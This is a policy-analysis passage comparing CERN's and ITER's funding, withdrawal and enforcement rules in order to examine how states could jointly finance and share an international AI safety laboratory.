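Larger European projects have borrowed CERN's name or its structure, though their purpose isn't safety. In the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025), Ursula von der Leyen described a plan for huge AI data centres as "akin to a CERN for AI". According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, a spokeswoman later told Swiss journalists that the reference was symbolic, and Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might not be allowed to join the project.

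The EU opened the competition to build these centres in July 2026. It wants four smaller ones, with up to €1 billion of public money each, and three larger ones, with up to €2 billion each, for a total of up to €10 billion. The Commission had allocated €1 billion and hoped for another €4 billion from the next long-term EU budget, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*. France offered to order €100 million of computing capacity, but only from a centre in France, Agence Europe reported. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens object to using the name CERN for distributed computing sites. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they call for a single research centre with long-term public funding.

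On 2 December 2026, seven European states launched something closer to that, the European Future AI Initiative. The non-profit laboratory will study subjects such as models of the physical world and AI for scientific research. Companies have promised €800 million over five years, partly as computing and engineering help. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the governments are only "studying" a contribution of 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years. At €1.50 an hour, that would be worth €750 million, nearly as much as the companies' share, but no state has said how many hours it would provide.

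No government appears to have offered money for a safety laboratory that states would own together, as they do CERN.

### How CERN's members pay

CERN's founding convention, in force since 1954, obliges each member to pay a share of the budget based on its net national income, averaged over three recent years. If a country's income drops by 6% in one year, its average falls by only 2% at first, so a recession changes its share gradually. Germany pays the most, roughly a fifth. The 25 members together pay around 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year.

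The members set the total by voting in the CERN Council, where each has one vote and approving the budget takes a two-thirds majority. A government that loses the vote still owes its share. The Council agrees on spending plans several years ahead because CERN has to order equipment that takes years to build, but members vote on each annual budget.

A government that wants to pay less can try to negotiate a lower contribution instead of defaulting. In 1996 Germany, which was paying for reunification, pressed for a cut. CERN's Council reduced all members' contributions by more than 7% and let CERN borrow to finish the Large Hadron Collider, its main particle accelerator. A delivery ratio would not show this cut, because members kept paying what they owed, which was now less.

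A CERN member loses its vote once its unpaid contributions exceed what it owed for the current year and the year before, unless two thirds of the members accept that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. The Council can also expel a member that fails to meet its obligations. Expulsion is a much stronger penalty than losing a vote at the UN, because the state would lose its place in the laboratory. CERN's annual accounts record unpaid contributions, but how much members have recently paid late is unconfirmed. The main evidence that they pay reliably enough is that CERN has run for seven decades and built a series of expensive accelerators mostly with their money.

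A CERN member can leave at the end of the year after it gives notice. A government that gave notice in January 2027 would therefore owe contributions until the end of 2028. This means CERN's treaty binds a member for two years at most, compared with up to 20 for an IFFIm agreement. CFG writes that CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding, but the convention's seven-year minimum ran from 1954 and ended in 1961.

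Few members have used their right to withdraw from CERN. Yugoslavia left for financial reasons in 1961, as soon as it could. Spain joined that year, withdrew in 1969 under Francisco Franco because of the cost, and returned in 1983 under an elected government. It saved 14 years of contributions, but during that time its physicists lacked member-state standing at the main laboratory for their field.

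Austria almost left CERN in 2009. Its science minister announced the withdrawal to save about €20 million a year, but after protests from scientists the chancellor overruled him within two weeks. This is fairly good evidence that members keep paying because of the facility itself, since Austria could legally leave and its minister wanted to.

CERN has excluded Russia, an observer rather than a member, for political reasons. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the CERN Council suspended the country's observer status, and in November 2024 it let the cooperation agreement expire. As a result, CERN lost Russia's contribution of about 4.5% of the combined budget of the Large Hadron Collider's experiments, and hundreds of scientists had to end their work there.

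CERN's treaty doesn't guarantee money for new machines. CERN wanted $17 billion from European countries for its next collider but had not secured it by 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google CEO Funds AI Research at Europe’s Top Physics Hub CERN*. Members are legally required to fund the budgets they approve, but they can decline to approve a larger one.

### ITER: parts instead of cash

ITER's seven members signed their agreement in 2006. The European Union, as host, pays five elevenths of the construction cost, and each of the other six pays one eleventh. The shares change once the reactor is running.

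| Member | Share of construction | Share of operation |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 45.5% | 34% |
| Japan, United States (each) | 9.1% | 13% |
| China, India, Russia, South Korea (each) | 9.1% | 10% |

ITER's members provide about 90% of their share of construction costs as finished parts and 10% as cash. The agreement assigns each part a fixed value in a special accounting unit. If a member receives credit for €100 million and the part costs €160 million to make, the member covers the extra €60 million. Members therefore can't set the value of their own contributions, whereas Nvidia put its own price on the computing it donated. But members don't have to report what their parts cost, so nobody knows the total. In 2018 an American energy official estimated it at $65 billion, while ITER put it at about $22 billion.

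Contributing parts instead of cash made the project easier to defend at home. A government could tell its legislature that most of the money would go to domestic companies, which would also learn to build fusion equipment. To spread that knowledge, members split up the production of even identical components. Europe and Japan both make the largest magnets, Europe and South Korea both make sections of the reactor vessel, and six members made superconducting material for the magnets. Members had to build several production lines where one might have been enough, and then make the parts fit together. In 2022 ITER needed to repair vessel sections whose edges did not line up properly for welding, and cooling pipes that had cracked.

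One member's delay also does more harm when members contribute parts instead of cash. If one member pays cash late, the others' money can still buy most of what the project needs, but it can't quickly replace a missing section of a reactor vessel. If seven members each have a 90% chance of delivering their parts on time, the chance that all seven do so is only 48%.

The United States has been an unreliable partner in ITER. It left during planning in the late 1990s and came back in 2003. For fiscal year 2008, the administration requested $160 million and Congress provided $10.7 million. In 2017 the United States contributed about $50 million, less than half of the planned $105 million, and the administration proposed another low figure for 2018. ITER's director, Bernard Bigot, warned that the shortfall would delay the project. Congress then provided $122 million for 2018 and about twice that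 in later years.

It is hard to say how much the American shortfalls delayed ITER, because faulty parts, poor coordination and the pandemic also disrupted the project. When members signed the agreement, they hoped to build the reactor for around €5 billion and switch it on in 2016. Under the latest schedule that could be confirmed, which ITER announced in July 2024, research would begin in 2034 and operation with real fusion fuel in 2039. That schedule added about €5 billion to the cost.

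### What members would lose by leaving

ITER's treaty binds its members more tightly than CERN's does. No member could leave during the first ten years, the host can't leave at all, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction. Yet Congress withheld most of the American money in 2008 without a serious penalty. CERN's members can leave with at most two years' notice, and they have mostly stayed. The legal duty therefore doesn't explain much of the difference in members' reliability, though it gives a research ministry a good argument when the finance ministry wants cuts.

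Access to the facility is a more convincing reason, but CERN doesn't strictly reserve it for members. Bloomberg reports that more than 2,000 of the 13,000 researchers who conduct experiments at CERN come from institutions in the United States, which isn't a member. American agencies do pay towards equipment and experiments, including $531 million for the Large Hadron Collider. Unlike outsiders, members get a vote and better access to jobs and contracts. If a member state has few contracts, CERN's purchasing rules can let a company from that state match a lower bid from elsewhere.

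A shared machine also gives states a stronger incentive to keep paying as the work advances. Suppose a state owes $10 million towards a laboratory that will be worth $14 million to it when finished and nothing if abandoned. At the outset, paying the full $10 million would bring a net gain of $4 million. After the state has paid $8 million, paying the last $2 million secures the full $14 million. In the five-state programme of published tests, by contrast, the return on each additional dollar stays the same.

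A member can still leave if it finds a better use for the money. Britain took part in ITER through the EU's nuclear research programme, and its companies won contracts. In 2023, after Brexit, it decided not to rejoin and to spend up to £650 million on fusion research at home instead. Members also can't easily expel a state that makes a part they need. ITER kept Russia as a full member after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and a large Russian magnet arrived in 2023.

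An AI laboratory's machines would lose value much faster than CERN's. CFG puts the average life of AI chips at four years, while the Large Hadron Collider has been running since 2008. If chips made up €15 billion of the €25 billion for data centres, replacing them every four years would cost €3.75 billion a year, more than twice what all of CERN's members pay together. A government that stayed in order to use a finished machine would soon have to decide whether to help pay for its replacement.

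### Excluding non-payers from safety research

A joint AI safety laboratory could give only paying members computing time, staff positions and any access it negotiated to companies' models, but it could not keep its published findings from other states. Whether this is enough to make states pay depends on how much of the laboratory's value comes from the benefits it can withhold.

In the five-state example, each state gets $20 million of value if all five pay $10 million. Suppose the laboratory reserves part of that value for payers. The table shows one state's choice when the other four pay.

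| Value reserved for payers | Net gain if the state pays | Net gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $16m |
| 25% | $10m | $12m |
| 37.5% | $10m | $10m |
| 50% | $10m | $8m |

Paying becomes the better choice once the laboratory reserves more than 37.5%, but this result depends on how many of the others pay. At 50%, if only three of the other four pay, the state gains $6 million whether it pays or not. If only two pay, it is better off keeping its money. Exclusion can keep a full group together, but it is much less effective at getting one started. A rule that collects the money only once everyone has joined would help with that.

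The strongest reason not to exclude anyone is that safety research does the most good when careless developers use it. If a laboratory found a way to stop models from helping people build biological weapons but hid it from a country that hadn't paid, developers there might release a model without the safeguard. Someone could then use that model to build a weapon that kills people in the countries that had paid. A physics laboratory that kept its data private would slow science but wouldn't endanger its own members.

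Ho and colleagues suggest publishing the safety findings and letting members own or cheaply license other innovations with commercial value, and they cite CERN's approach as a precedent. Safety and capabilities overlap in AI, which makes it harder to separate what to publish from what to license. The laboratory would also have to keep producing things that companies want to buy, which could draw its researchers away from safety. CFG's laboratory would depend on licensing for part of its income from the start.

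A better answer is to withhold only what is scarce. If the laboratory refuses a non-member 1,000 hours of computing, a member's researchers can use them, whereas hiding a finding hurts the non-member and benefits nobody else. Jobs, contracts and seats on the board that chooses the research are also scarce, so the laboratory can reserve them for members too. CERN broadly works this way. Its convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, and members still pay over a billion francs a year.

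CERN's example applies only partly to AI safety, because physicists depend on the accelerator but much AI safety research needs no unique machine. Ho and colleagues note that outsiders can write tests using ordinary access to a company's model, and that research on a model's inner workings requires access to its parameters but often doesn't require the newest model. The scarce resource would more often be access to unreleased models, which developers control. Exclusion would also matter least to the United States, which has the leading companies and plenty of computing at home, and to Britain, which already has its own access.

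Some findings would stay secret in any case. A detailed description of how to make a model produce a working cyberattack is dangerous to publish, so the laboratory would share it only with people it trusted. CFG proposes two levels of membership. Full members would pay substantially more, vote and use the more sensitive models. This ties access to both payment and trust, which can conflict. A poor country with a careful institute may need a warning more urgently than a rich one, and a government that has paid its full share may still be unable to keep a secret. The laboratory could charge for votes and computing and give urgent warnings to anyone who can act on them safely, although each free warning would leave it slightly less to charge for.

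Governments could also apply pressure through access to chips or markets rather than through the laboratory. Belfield would make access to advanced AI chips the main incentive for joining international AI institutions, which would require agreement from the few countries that control the supply. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on safety testing, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Both proposals leave safety findings open to all, but LaForge and Orr's condition applies to companies, so it could enforce testing without making any government pay for the laboratory.
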